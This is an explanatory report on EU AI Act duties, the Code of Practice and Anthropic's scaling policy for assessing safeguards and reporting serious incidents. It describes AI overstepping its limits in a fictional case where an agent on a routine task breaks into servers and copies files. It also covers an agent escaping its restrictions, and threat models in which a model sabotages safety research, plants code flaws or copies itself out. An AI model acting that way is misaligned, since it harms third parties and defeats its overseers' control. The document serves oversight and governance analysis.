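# How frontier AI developers assess the adequacy of their safeguards and report serious incidents, and where practice lags the rules

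## The duty to assess safeguards and the duty to report incidents

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write prose and software, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the best known. Lawmakers in the European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) now expect these companies to assess in writing, with reasons, whether their safeguards are good enough for the risks their models pose, and to report serious incidents in writing to a public authority. The form of these duties varies by jurisdiction.

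A company should assess its safeguards before any harm occurs, while it can still hold back a release. The assessment commits the company to a claim that someone can check later. The incident report comes after the harm and serves people outside the company. In draft guidance on incident reporting for "high-risk" AI systems (the EU's category for AI in sensitive uses, such as biometric identification), the European Commission (2025) gives its purposes as timely corrective action by authorities, more transparency and, through these, public trust. Incident reports can also reveal errors in the assessments. If a developer wrote in March that its containment was sufficient and an AI agent got out in June, the March assessment contained an error that the next one should explain.

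### Who owes these duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for models on "providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and does not use the term "frontier developer". The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, treats a company as a provider if it develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free. Systemic risk is risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market because of a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

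Nobody can measure that directly, so the Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, that threshold is under review. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in the systemic-risk class. Newer models have since overtaken all four, so the class is much broader than the current frontier.

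A company that offers the model in the EU has these duties wherever it is based. The duties can also apply when a model has no outside customers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts some purely internal use as placing a model on the market, if the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

### Safety frameworks and three different judgements

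A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which risks it tracks, the thresholds at which it will act, and the safeguards it will use. For example, a framework might say that once a model can give a novice real help towards a biological weapon, the company will release it only with certain filters and protections against theft. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out steps and deadlines for signatories, who must produce both a framework and a model report. The framework describes the company's general method, which the model report applies to a particular model. According to CSET, the report must justify in detail why the developer found that model's risks acceptable.

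The Code also has providers set their criteria for acceptable risk in advance, because a company with a finished model, a launch date and a rival about to ship has a strong incentive to accept more risk than it had planned to. Written criteria make that harder to justify. But providers choose the criteria themselves, and CSET noted in 2025 that reviews of the industry had found acceptable-risk thresholds almost universally undefined.

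It therefore matters what someone means when they call a developer's safeguards adequate. They may mean that the framework's thresholds and safeguards would keep risk low enough if the company followed them. They may mean that the company has done what its framework requires. Or they may mean that the risk remaining from a particular model, with all safeguards in place, is acceptable.

Any combination of answers is possible. A developer can fully follow a framework that omits the risk of losing control of its own models. Another can write an excellent framework and then skip a test in the week before launch. A third can write a poor framework and follow it badly, yet still release a model of acceptable risk because the model is too weak to help anyone do much harm.

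Adherence and adequacy also require different evidence. An *adherence assessment* is a documented check on whether the developer followed its own framework. It relies mostly on records of which tests the framework called for, when staff ran them, and who signed off, so an auditor could complete it without holding any view about biological weapons. An *adequacy assessment* is a documented judgement, with reasons and evidence, on whether a framework or a model's safeguards suffice for the risks. Judging a framework requires an argument about threats and how well safeguards hold up, which records of compliance can't replace. Judging one model requires its test results and reasoning about what those results imply for real-world risk. A company that publishes only an adherence assessment provides useful evidence that it followed its framework, but leaves open whether the framework is adequate.

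(The Commission and the member states have also endorsed the Code itself as an "adequate" way for providers to demonstrate compliance. That is a verdict on the Code. It tells us nothing about whether any particular company's safeguards work.)

### A long system card with no assessment in it

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, which describes the model and how it was tested. Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, releases a model with a 140-page card. The model scored 71% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, up from 58% for its predecessor. It refused 98.6% of a set of dangerous requests. Outside testers spent forty hours attacking the filters and found two ways through, both of which Larkfield has fixed. The card ends with the announcement that the model is now available with the company's standard safeguards.

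All of this is real evidence, and the amount of it may reassure a reader, but the card contains no judgement about whether the safeguards suffice. Larkfield never says at what point the model becomes useful to someone who wants to make a pathogen, so a reader can't tell whether 71% is above or below it. The model answered 1.4% of dangerous requests, which would mean 140 answers a day if users sent 10,000 such requests. That could be trivial if an attacker needs fifty good answers in a row, or alarming if one is enough. Finding two ways through in forty hours could mean that only two existed, or that a third would have taken forty-one hours. The card's 140 pages also give no result that would have led Larkfield to hold the model back.

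An adequacy assessment could be far shorter than the card. In it, Larkfield would state whether the model is above or below a threshold set beforehand and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be without safeguards. It would then explain why the filters and security measures reduce that risk enough, identify the weakest part of that argument, and name who accepted the remaining risk. The assessment would need the test scores as evidence, so the complaint against the card is only that Larkfield reported them without going on to assess whether its safeguards were adequate.

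### What Article 55 requires

Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act puts four duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models to identify and mitigate systemic risks; assess and mitigate those risks, including those from a model's development, sale or use; handle serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The Act gives little detail on the duty to assess. It requires providers to "assess and mitigate", and CSET observed that it is unclear what this means in practice. The idea of a reasoned document that compares a model's risks with criteria set in advance comes from the Code. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on such a code to show compliance, but a provider that declines to sign still has to comply with the Act in another way.

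The wording on incidents is fuller. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them, and where appropriate to national authorities. Reporting depends on tracking, because a company cannot report an incident it has not detected. The Act does not define "without undue delay" in days, though the Code does set some deadlines for its signatories. Whether a report is late under the Act therefore depends on when the company knew of the incident, when it reported it, and how it justifies the time in between.

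### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other mishap involving an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four kinds of harm. These are death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

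The word "leads" implies that harm must have happened. If an agent escapes its restrictions and staff stop it before it damages anything, Article 55, on its plain wording, does not oblige the provider to report the near miss. That is an odd result for a regime concerned with large-scale risks, where near misses may be most of the evidence available before a disaster. The word "indirectly", however, broadens the duty to include harms at the end of long causal chains.

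The thresholds for a serious incident are partly guesswork, but the Commission's draft guidance, summarised by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), suggests how to interpret them. Serious harm to health includes life-threatening illness, impairment of the body (even temporary), a stay in hospital, and medical intervention to prevent any of these. Disruption of infrastructure is serious if it creates an imminent threat to life or physical safety. It is irreversible if, for example, a facility must be rebuilt or essential data such as patient records cannot be restored. By this standard, an attack that shuts down a hospital's network for two days would not meet the infrastructure threshold if the hospital had good backups, though it might still count because of harm to patients.

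The fundamental-rights part of the reporting duty could turn out to be the broadest. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so an intrusion that exposes personal records may qualify as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. Taylor Wessing calls this part of the duty innovative and challenging.

The draft guidance concerns Article 73, the separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, and expressly excludes Article 55, as Freshfields, another law firm, also points out. A model provider that applies these readings to Article 55 is therefore making an educated guess. Even for the companies the guidance does address, DLA Piper (2025) found many of the definition's terms undefined or vague, and reported broad criticism from industry about this.

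The definition also fits the duty awkwardly, because Article 3(49) concerns AI *systems*, the products that people use, while Article 55 binds the providers of *models*, which are built into those products. A developer whose model runs in thousands of other firms' software will often learn of harm only if one of those firms tells it.

It is even harder to tell how the duties apply to events before release. Article 2(8) of the Act, as archived in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, excludes research, testing and development from the Act's scope until a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Yet Article 55 covers risks that stem from development. The two provisions may be consistent if the duties extend to a model's earlier development once the provider has released it. But if an unreleased model caused harm during an internal test, the provider could argue that it had no duties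 to the AI Office, and the AI Office could contest that. US state laws set different limits. California's SB 53, for example, uses the narrower term "critical safety incident".

### When the duties began to bind

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The chapter on general-purpose models, including Article 55, has applied since 2 August 2025. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, on ai-act-law.eu, lists Article 101, which covers fines for these providers, as one exception to that date. The AI Office's enforcement powers, including the powers to demand information and impose fines, followed on 2 August 2026.

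For a year, the duties existed but the AI Office could not compel anyone to perform them. A provider that failed to report a serious incident in November 2025 still broke the law, whether or not anyone could fine it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) described the office as able to engage with providers only informally during that year. The European Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that the office received information from providers in that period and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, which remain its first tool of choice. Outsiders know little about what was said in those dialogues.

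Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A missing model report for one of these older models is not yet a breach.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus", amended the Act in the summer of 2026. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but left Article 55 and the definition of a serious incident unchanged. It also added a reporting channel for cases where a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model. Reports of serious incidents involving such a system will in most cases go to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

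### Four senses of lag

Practice can lag these rules in four ways, and they call for different evidence.

A company most clearly falls short of these duties when it does not perform one at all. It might release a model without assessing whether its safeguards are adequate, or fail to tell any authority about a reportable incident.

Establishing that a company performed a duty *late* is harder. An assessment is late if it follows the release it should have informed, so an observer needs only the dates of the assessment and the release. To judge whether an incident report is late under the text of Article 55 alone, an observer also needs to know when the company understood what had happened, and companies seldom publish that.

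A developer can also *perform a duty without documenting it*. Staff may have debated a model for weeks and reached a sensible decision, but if nobody wrote down the reasons, they will have to reconstruct them for a regulator who asks a year later. For incidents, the lack of documentation is itself a failure, since Article 55 requires providers to document them.

Finally, a developer may perform a duty *where outsiders cannot check*. Under the Code, as CSET complained, providers publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market and publication is necessary to deal with the risk. A developer may therefore have sent the AI Office a careful assessment and a prompt incident report while the public sees neither. Any fault then lies with the rule. Outsiders cannot infer from the lack of a public report that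 the developer sent none, and if it says it sent one, they cannot tell from that statement what the report contained or when it arrived.

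## The EU Code of Practice and its steps and deadlines

The Code of Practice gives its signatories the specific steps and deadlines that Article 55 lacks. Independent chairs and vice-chairs selected by the AI Office wrote the Code over several drafts, with hundreds of written comments from outside, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments, most divided into numbered measures, for providers of models with systemic risk.

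The Code's drafters wrote that adhering to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, providers can rely on the Code until European standards take effect, in August 2027 or later.

### From adequacy assessment to framework assessment

The second draft, from December 2024, included a commitment that covered both adherence and adequacy assessments. Providers told the drafters that it would create too much paperwork for too little gain in safety. They objected most to the adherence assessment and to the frequency of the assessments, and preferred to reassess only when something material had changed.

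The third draft, published on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025), gave them much of what they wanted. It removed the adherence assessment and kept a separate commitment, II.9, on adequacy alone (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

II.9 would have required signatories to write a *model-specific adequacy assessment* for most new models. They would have had to send it to the AI Office within four weeks of notifying the office that the model had crossed, or would cross, the Act's computing threshold. A company can foresee crossing the threshold before training ends, so the assessment could have arrived while the model was still in development. It would have covered how the company was building the model, the risks it had identified, the model's expected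 abilities, and the planned safeguards. It would also have covered risks that could arise during development. The drafters' examples included security too weak for the model's expected abilities, a model able to undermine its own safeguards, and AI that made the company's researchers five times as productive.

II.9 also required a *framework adequacy assessment* every 12 months, or sooner if the company learned of a material change that could significantly undermine its framework. The company had to judge whether its safeguards were still proportionate to the models it planned to release in the next year, and whether there was strong reason to believe that it would follow the framework over that year. Its board, or a similar independent body, had to receive each assessment within five business days of its completion.

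The final Code removes II.9 and no longer requires the model-specific assessment as a separate document. It keeps the yearly assessment as the "Framework assessment" in Measure 1.3. A signatory must complete one when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined, or will materially undermine, the adequacy of its framework or its adherence to it. Otherwise, it must complete one every 12 months, counted from the day it places the model on the market. For a model released in September 2025, the first assessment was due by September 2026.

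The drafters gave three examples of grounds for an earlier assessment:

- The company is about to change how it develops models, in a way that could foreseeably make the risks of at least one of them unacceptable.
- Serious incidents or near misses, involving its own models or similar ones, are likely to indicate that the risks of at least one of its models are unacceptable.
- The risks of a model have changed materially or are likely to, for example because a safeguard has become less effective.

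The assessment covers adequacy and adherence. For adequacy, the company judges whether the processes and measures in its framework are appropriate for the risks of its models, given how it develops, sells and uses them now and how it expects to do so over the next 12 months. For adherence, it must list any departures from the framework since the last assessment, with the reasons, and any measures needed to keep to it in future. If either list points to future lapses, the company must write a plan to prevent them.

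The final Code restored the adherence requirement and made it more demanding by requiring companies to record their past lapses in writing. Under the third draft, a company's yearly assessment only had to predict its future adherence, although updated model reports also had to cover adherence for the model in question.

The AI Office may never see that list. Measure 1.4 gives the office unredacted access to the framework and every update within five business days of confirmation, which is when the company's own approvals are complete. The measure does not mention the assessment, so a company that concludes its framework is fine and changes nothing has no update to send. If the assessment leads to changes, the office learns more, because the company must attach a changelog explaining how and why it updated the framework. The office can also ask for the assessment, and Measure 10.1 has signatories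 keep track of their key risk decisions for that purpose, but the office would have to know there was something worth asking for.

The loss of the model-specific assessment is arguably the larger change. At that early stage, a company now only needs a confirmed framework, due no later than four weeks after it notifies the office about the model and no later than two weeks before release. The framework must estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far, but it need not describe the model now in training. The providers' complaint about paperwork was partly fair, since forecasts and plans written mid-training may be out of date by release. But a document that arrives at release comes too late to help with problems during training.

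### What a model report must argue

The model report is therefore the AI Office's main document on a particular model. Measure 7.2 requires the company to explain why the model's risks are acceptable, describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to go ahead, including whether outside evaluators or governments influenced the decision.

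Every signatory's criteria for acceptable risk must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. It then adds a safety margin because testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, the model may improve after the tests, and users may find ways around the safeguards.

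Larkfield, the fictional company with the 140-page system card, would have to add a good deal to satisfy this requirement. Its model report might explain that the next risk tier starts at 80% on the virology test, and that its model scored 71%. It might then argue that nine points is a sufficient margin because its testers' best efforts to elicit higher scores had gained only three. It would also name a condition that would invalidate the argument, such as new software tools that raise the score past 80%. This would improve on the card because readers could dispute each step.

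With their argument, signatories must provide all test results relevant to understanding the risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, and a description of the safeguards' limitations. They must also include any available reports by independent evaluators who took part in the testing. If no independent evaluators took part, signatories must justify that.

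A company must send the AI Office its full report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. It can send the report up to 15 business days late if the office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the justification but need not include the test results, so the office may not receive most of the evidence until three weeks after the model's public release.

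Measure 7.6 governs what happens next. A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The drafters' examples are that:

- one of the conditions it named in advance has come true;
- the model's abilities or tendencies have changed materially, for example through further training or access to new tools;
- people are using the model in materially different ways;
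- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- better testing methods, or doubts about the old tests, suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong.

If the company changes the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. In other cases the update should take "a reasonable amount of time", which the Code does not define in days. Once the update is confirmed, the company has five business days to share the new version. The company controls when this period starts, because it does not begin while the update is awaiting an executive's approval.

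For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must send an updated report at least every six months. The third draft had explicitly moved away from a six-monthly cycle, so the final Code is stricter on this point. The requirement has exceptions, for instance when the model has not changed since the last report or when the company will release a more capable one within a month. A developer that replaces its best model every few months may rarely reach the six-month mark, though each replacement generally needs a model report.

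### Finding and reporting serious incidents

Commitment 9 covers incidents, starting with how to detect them. Signatories must "consider" the monitoring methods listed in Measure 3.5, but they can choose which to use. These methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, privacy-preserving logs, and watching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Other duties are firmer. A signatory that builds products on its own model must monitor the model in those products. Signatories must also review outside sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Finally, they must make it easier for users and for firms that build on their models to report incidents, by telling them about any direct reporting channels. This should help developers learn of harm in other firms' products.

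The drafters also argued for keeping records before anything goes wrong, because by the time a company learns of a serious incident, the relevant information may be scattered across several firms or overwritten.

An initial report must cover seven things, to the best of the company's knowledge:

1. when the incident started and ended;
2. the harm and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
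4. the model involved;
5. what material exists on the model's role;
6. what the company has done or intends to do in response;
7. what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do.

Two further items can wait for later reports. One is a root cause analysis, including the model outputs that contributed to the incident, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguards that failed. The other is any pattern from the company's monitoring that may be connected to the incident, including data on near misses. A company must still report while its investigation is unfinished, and must record in the report anything it does not yet know.

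The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Days to the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a model copying them out itself | 5 |
| A person's death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 |

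Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be well after it hears of the incident itself. A company must report even without proof if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. It can miss a deadline only in exceptional circumstances.

The drafters adapted this scheme from Article 73, the Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems, and loosened it between the third draft and the final Code. The third draft required companies to report "immediately" and treated the number of days as an outer limit, but the final text keeps only the limit. In the third draft, the reporting period for cyber incidents started when the company learned of the incident itself. The ten-day deadline also covered "grave harm to a person's physical integrity" in that draft. It now covers only death, so a report on someone left in a coma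 is due in 15 days. The final text is stricter in one respect, because reasonable suspicion now triggers a report for infrastructure and cyber incidents as well.

The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but Article 3(49) of the Act does not list them among the four kinds of harm that make an incident serious, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. A signatory could argue that a breach that caused none of the four harms is not a serious incident and needs no report. The AI Office could answer that the drafters would have had little reason to set a deadline for breaches that other classes already covered. Measure 9.3 fits the second reading better, but the glossary gives some support to the first.

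While an incident remains unresolved, the company must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The Code sets no deadline for resolving an incident. If several similar incidents occur in the same period, the company can cover them all in one set of reports, following the deadlines for the first incident.

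Companies must keep their incident records for at least five years. The second draft required 12 months, and the third raised this to 36 after commenters said a year was too short. A long period matters because a regulator may start asking questions well after an incident.

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for serious incident reports. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), the template's fields follow the list in Commitment 9, and the Commission intends it as a way to show compliance with Article 55, so a company that never signed the Code could presumably use it too. The Commission's stated aim was more consistent and transparent reporting, as MLex reported in *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). The law firm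 network act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, noted the Commission's assurance, also in the Code, that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The template came three months after the duty took effect, but signatories already knew from Commitment 9 what a report had to contain, so the lack of a template was hardly an excuse for not reporting.

### A fictional breach, with dates

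Suppose that a customer gives a routine software task to an AI agent running on Larkfield's model, and on Monday 4 January 2027 the agent breaks into a web-hosting company's servers and copies its clients' files. The hosting company discovers the intrusion on Friday 8 January, stops it and announces it publicly. Larkfield's staff read about the incident on Monday 11 January in their routine review of news reports, but have no reason yet to connect it with their model.

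On Wednesday 13 January they find matching activity in their own logs. Larkfield is now aware of its model's involvement, and the five-day clock starts. The initial report is due on **Monday 18 January**. (The deadline for incidents is in days, while other parts of the Code use business days, so the weekend presumably counts.)

Larkfield can fill in most of the report by then. The incident ran from 4 to 8 January, the hosting company and its clients are the victims, and the logs show the model's role. Larkfield has suspended the customer's account and recommends that the AI Office alert other hosting companies. Larkfield states in the report that it does not know why the model broke into the servers.

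The stolen files turn out to include personal records, so the incident may also be a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The deadline for reporting such a breach is 15 days, which falls on 28 January, but the 18 January report already covered the event.

If Larkfield files on the day the report is due, the intermediate reports are due on **15 February** and **15 March**. The breach has also undermined the claim in Larkfield's model report that its agents stay within their permitted tasks. Larkfield revises the model report, its executives approve the new version on 1 March, and Larkfield must give the AI Office access to it by **8 March**. If the breach indicates that the model's risks are not acceptable, Larkfield must also carry out a framework assessment, which has no fixed deadline.

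On Friday 19 March, Larkfield finishes adding new restrictions on what its agents can reach, after helping the hosting company to restore its systems and reassessing the remaining risk. The incident is now resolved, so no report is due in April. The final report, with the root cause analysis, is due 60 days after the resolution, on **Tuesday 18 May**, which is 125 days after Larkfield became aware of the incident. Larkfield must keep the records it creates that day until at least 18 May 2032.

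The most important date here is 13 January, and only Larkfield knows it. Suppose an engineer had noticed the matching activity on 11 January and spent two days checking it. The AI Office could argue that Larkfield reasonably suspected its model's involvement from the 11th, so a report on the 18th was two days late. Larkfield could reply that the engineer had only a hunch. The AI Office would need Larkfield's internal messages to settle this.

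### Where near misses count

If the hosting company's defences had held and the agent had failed to get into the servers, the event would have been a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Larkfield would not have to file an incident report.

Measure 2.1 requires companies to consider information about near misses when they list the risks a model could pose. A near miss can also require a new framework assessment under Measure 1.3 and an updated model report under Measure 7.6. The final Code goes further on this than the third draft, which treated near misses as information to consider in an update, but whose list of triggers mentioned serious incidents and not near misses.

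A near miss can therefore reach the AI Office indirectly, through an updated model report. Larkfield would explain the update in the changelog and give the office access within five business days of confirming the new version. But it would do this only if it judged that the event had materially undermined its case for the model. If it decides that the attempt failed because its safeguards worked as planned, its case still holds and the office receives nothing. That conclusion may well be right, but Larkfield has an interest in reaching it, and no outsider can check it.

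The rules on "similar" models have a related weakness. A near miss at one developer should prompt others with comparable models to reconsider their own assessments. This is one of the best ideas in the Code, but it works only if those developers hear about the near miss. Developers don't have to report near misses, so others will learn of one only if the developer involved publishes it or someone leaks it.

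### Who is responsible inside the company

Much of this depends on judgements by particular people, such as whether a suspicion is reasonable or an argument materially undermined. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to allocate four responsibilities. The Code presumes that a large company has done so properly if it follows this model:

- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
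- **Ownership** of the risks belongs to executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research or product. They also manage the response to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring**, which includes conducting risk assessments, belongs to an executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer.
- **Assurance** belongs to someone like the head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the company's risk management is adequate.

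The arrangement puts the head of product in charge of responding to incidents the product caused. This makes sense because that person can order changes, but it also means that someone with an interest in keeping a launch on schedule may have the first say on whether the company "suspects" its model was involved. The chief risk officer and the auditors are there to counterbalance that interest. The third draft required an internal audit function organisationally independent of the executives, but the final measure omits that wording and accepts "an internal audit function, or equivalent".

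The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) interprets these rules. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, on the grounds that this measure most needs clarification. Its recommendations and detailed checklist draw on a legal analysis of the measure's wording, context and purpose, and on best practices from other safety-critical industries. By that date, the underlying duties had applied to companies for almost fifteen months, so the first signatories had to allocate risk responsibilities based on their own reading of the text.

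### Who signed

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI all signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act.

Meta still has to comply with Article 55 by other means, but a company that has not signed the Code has not promised to report a cyber breach within five days or to reassess its framework every year. If such a company took three weeks to report a breach, the AI Office would have to argue from the Act alone that the delay was "undue".

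A signatory that misses the five-day deadline and reports on day eight has broken its commitment under the Code. But the Code is not binding law, so the AI Office would still have to show a breach of Article 55, as it would for a non-signatory. The missed deadline would be strong evidence, since the company had accepted five days as reasonable. It is unsettled how differently the office will treat signatories and non-signatories. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026) reports that Christoph counts this among the early choices that will shape how seriously providers take the EU's approach.

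## Anthropic's scaling policy and risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, nearly two years before the final Code came out. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) calls a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026) is voluntary, covers only catastrophic risks, and leaves any legal duties that go further to separate documents. If the RSP lacks something the Code requires, Anthropic may have supplied it in a document that only the AI Office can see.

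### The pledge to pause

In earlier versions of the RSP, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2, 2025). The first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic would pause if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

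Version 3.0 dropped that promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It still has a duty to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Neither duty applies if Anthropic is in a close race and even one competitor with such a model cannot make that argument.

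Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Anthropic acknowledged this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument has some force, but it depends on whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes the world safer, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that. There is also evidence that the old promise worked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which announced the change, Anthropic credits the earlier policy with pushing it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

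The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In August, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) conceded that companies must sometimes be able to loosen their rules, but said the original idea was to agree in advance on what a company would do if a particular thing happened. He wanted companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a particular case should not count.

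Anthropic has since softened the wording. In version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from April, it made clear that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. In version 3.4, from July, it says it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the policy does not cover. An outsider could have detected a breach of the old promise, but would find it very hard to tell whether Anthropic had strongly considered pausing.

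### What Anthropic must now write down

Version 3.0 introduced two kinds of document. The first, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists public goals for security, alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments, but it promises to grade its progress openly and to try not to lower a goal merely because it is failing to meet it. By 2 April, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Outsiders can see the announcement but not the report, and the launch of the projects is little evidence that they will make anyone safer.

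The risk report matters more here because it assesses whether safeguards are adequate. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks. For each threat, Anthropic must set out the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also disclose notable departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. These requirements cover most of what the fictional Larkfield left out of its system card.

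The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the board's members. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the risk that other developers would create anyway. In most cases they learn of the decision after it is made.

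Version 3.0 requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewer would then see an almost unredacted copy and publish an opinion on the reasoning and the redactions. Version 3.2 also lets the Trust request a review and requires its approval of the reviewers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the Trust did not request a review of the August report.

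METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined only the February report's section on automated research and saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also drew on an unpublished supplement, which included Anthropic's internal review and some results from the company's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. An outside review of adequacy needs this kind of access.

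Anthropic has also changed its internal checks on risk reports. Version 3.0 assigned separate internal reviewers to look for weaknesses in a report, whereas in version 3.4 Anthropic promises only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback". Anthropic used to share the unredacted report with all staff who had regular clearance, but now guarantees it to at least 200 employees. The smaller guaranteed readership matters because the policy relies on employees to object if the public version is misleading. Anthropic must now also disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason for it.

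### From threat to rating in the August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covers the company's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models. It addresses misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the misalignment argument is the most formal of these and so the easiest to follow step by step.

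The threat is that a model deliberately does something that contributes to a catastrophe. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, including the model undermining safety research, planting hidden flaws in code, corrupting the training data of later models, and copying itself out of the company. Sloppy work and honest mistakes are excluded from this threat. In thezvi's view, the approach is too narrow. He argued that ruling out eight imagined routes is weak evidence about routes nobody has imagined, and that recent incidents at OpenAI had involved a good deal of incidental harm that did not require intent.

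Anthropic then divides the risk into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind:

*risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent*

The total risk is the sum of the three. Thezvi does not dispute the arithmetic, but he doubts that anyone can measure the terms.

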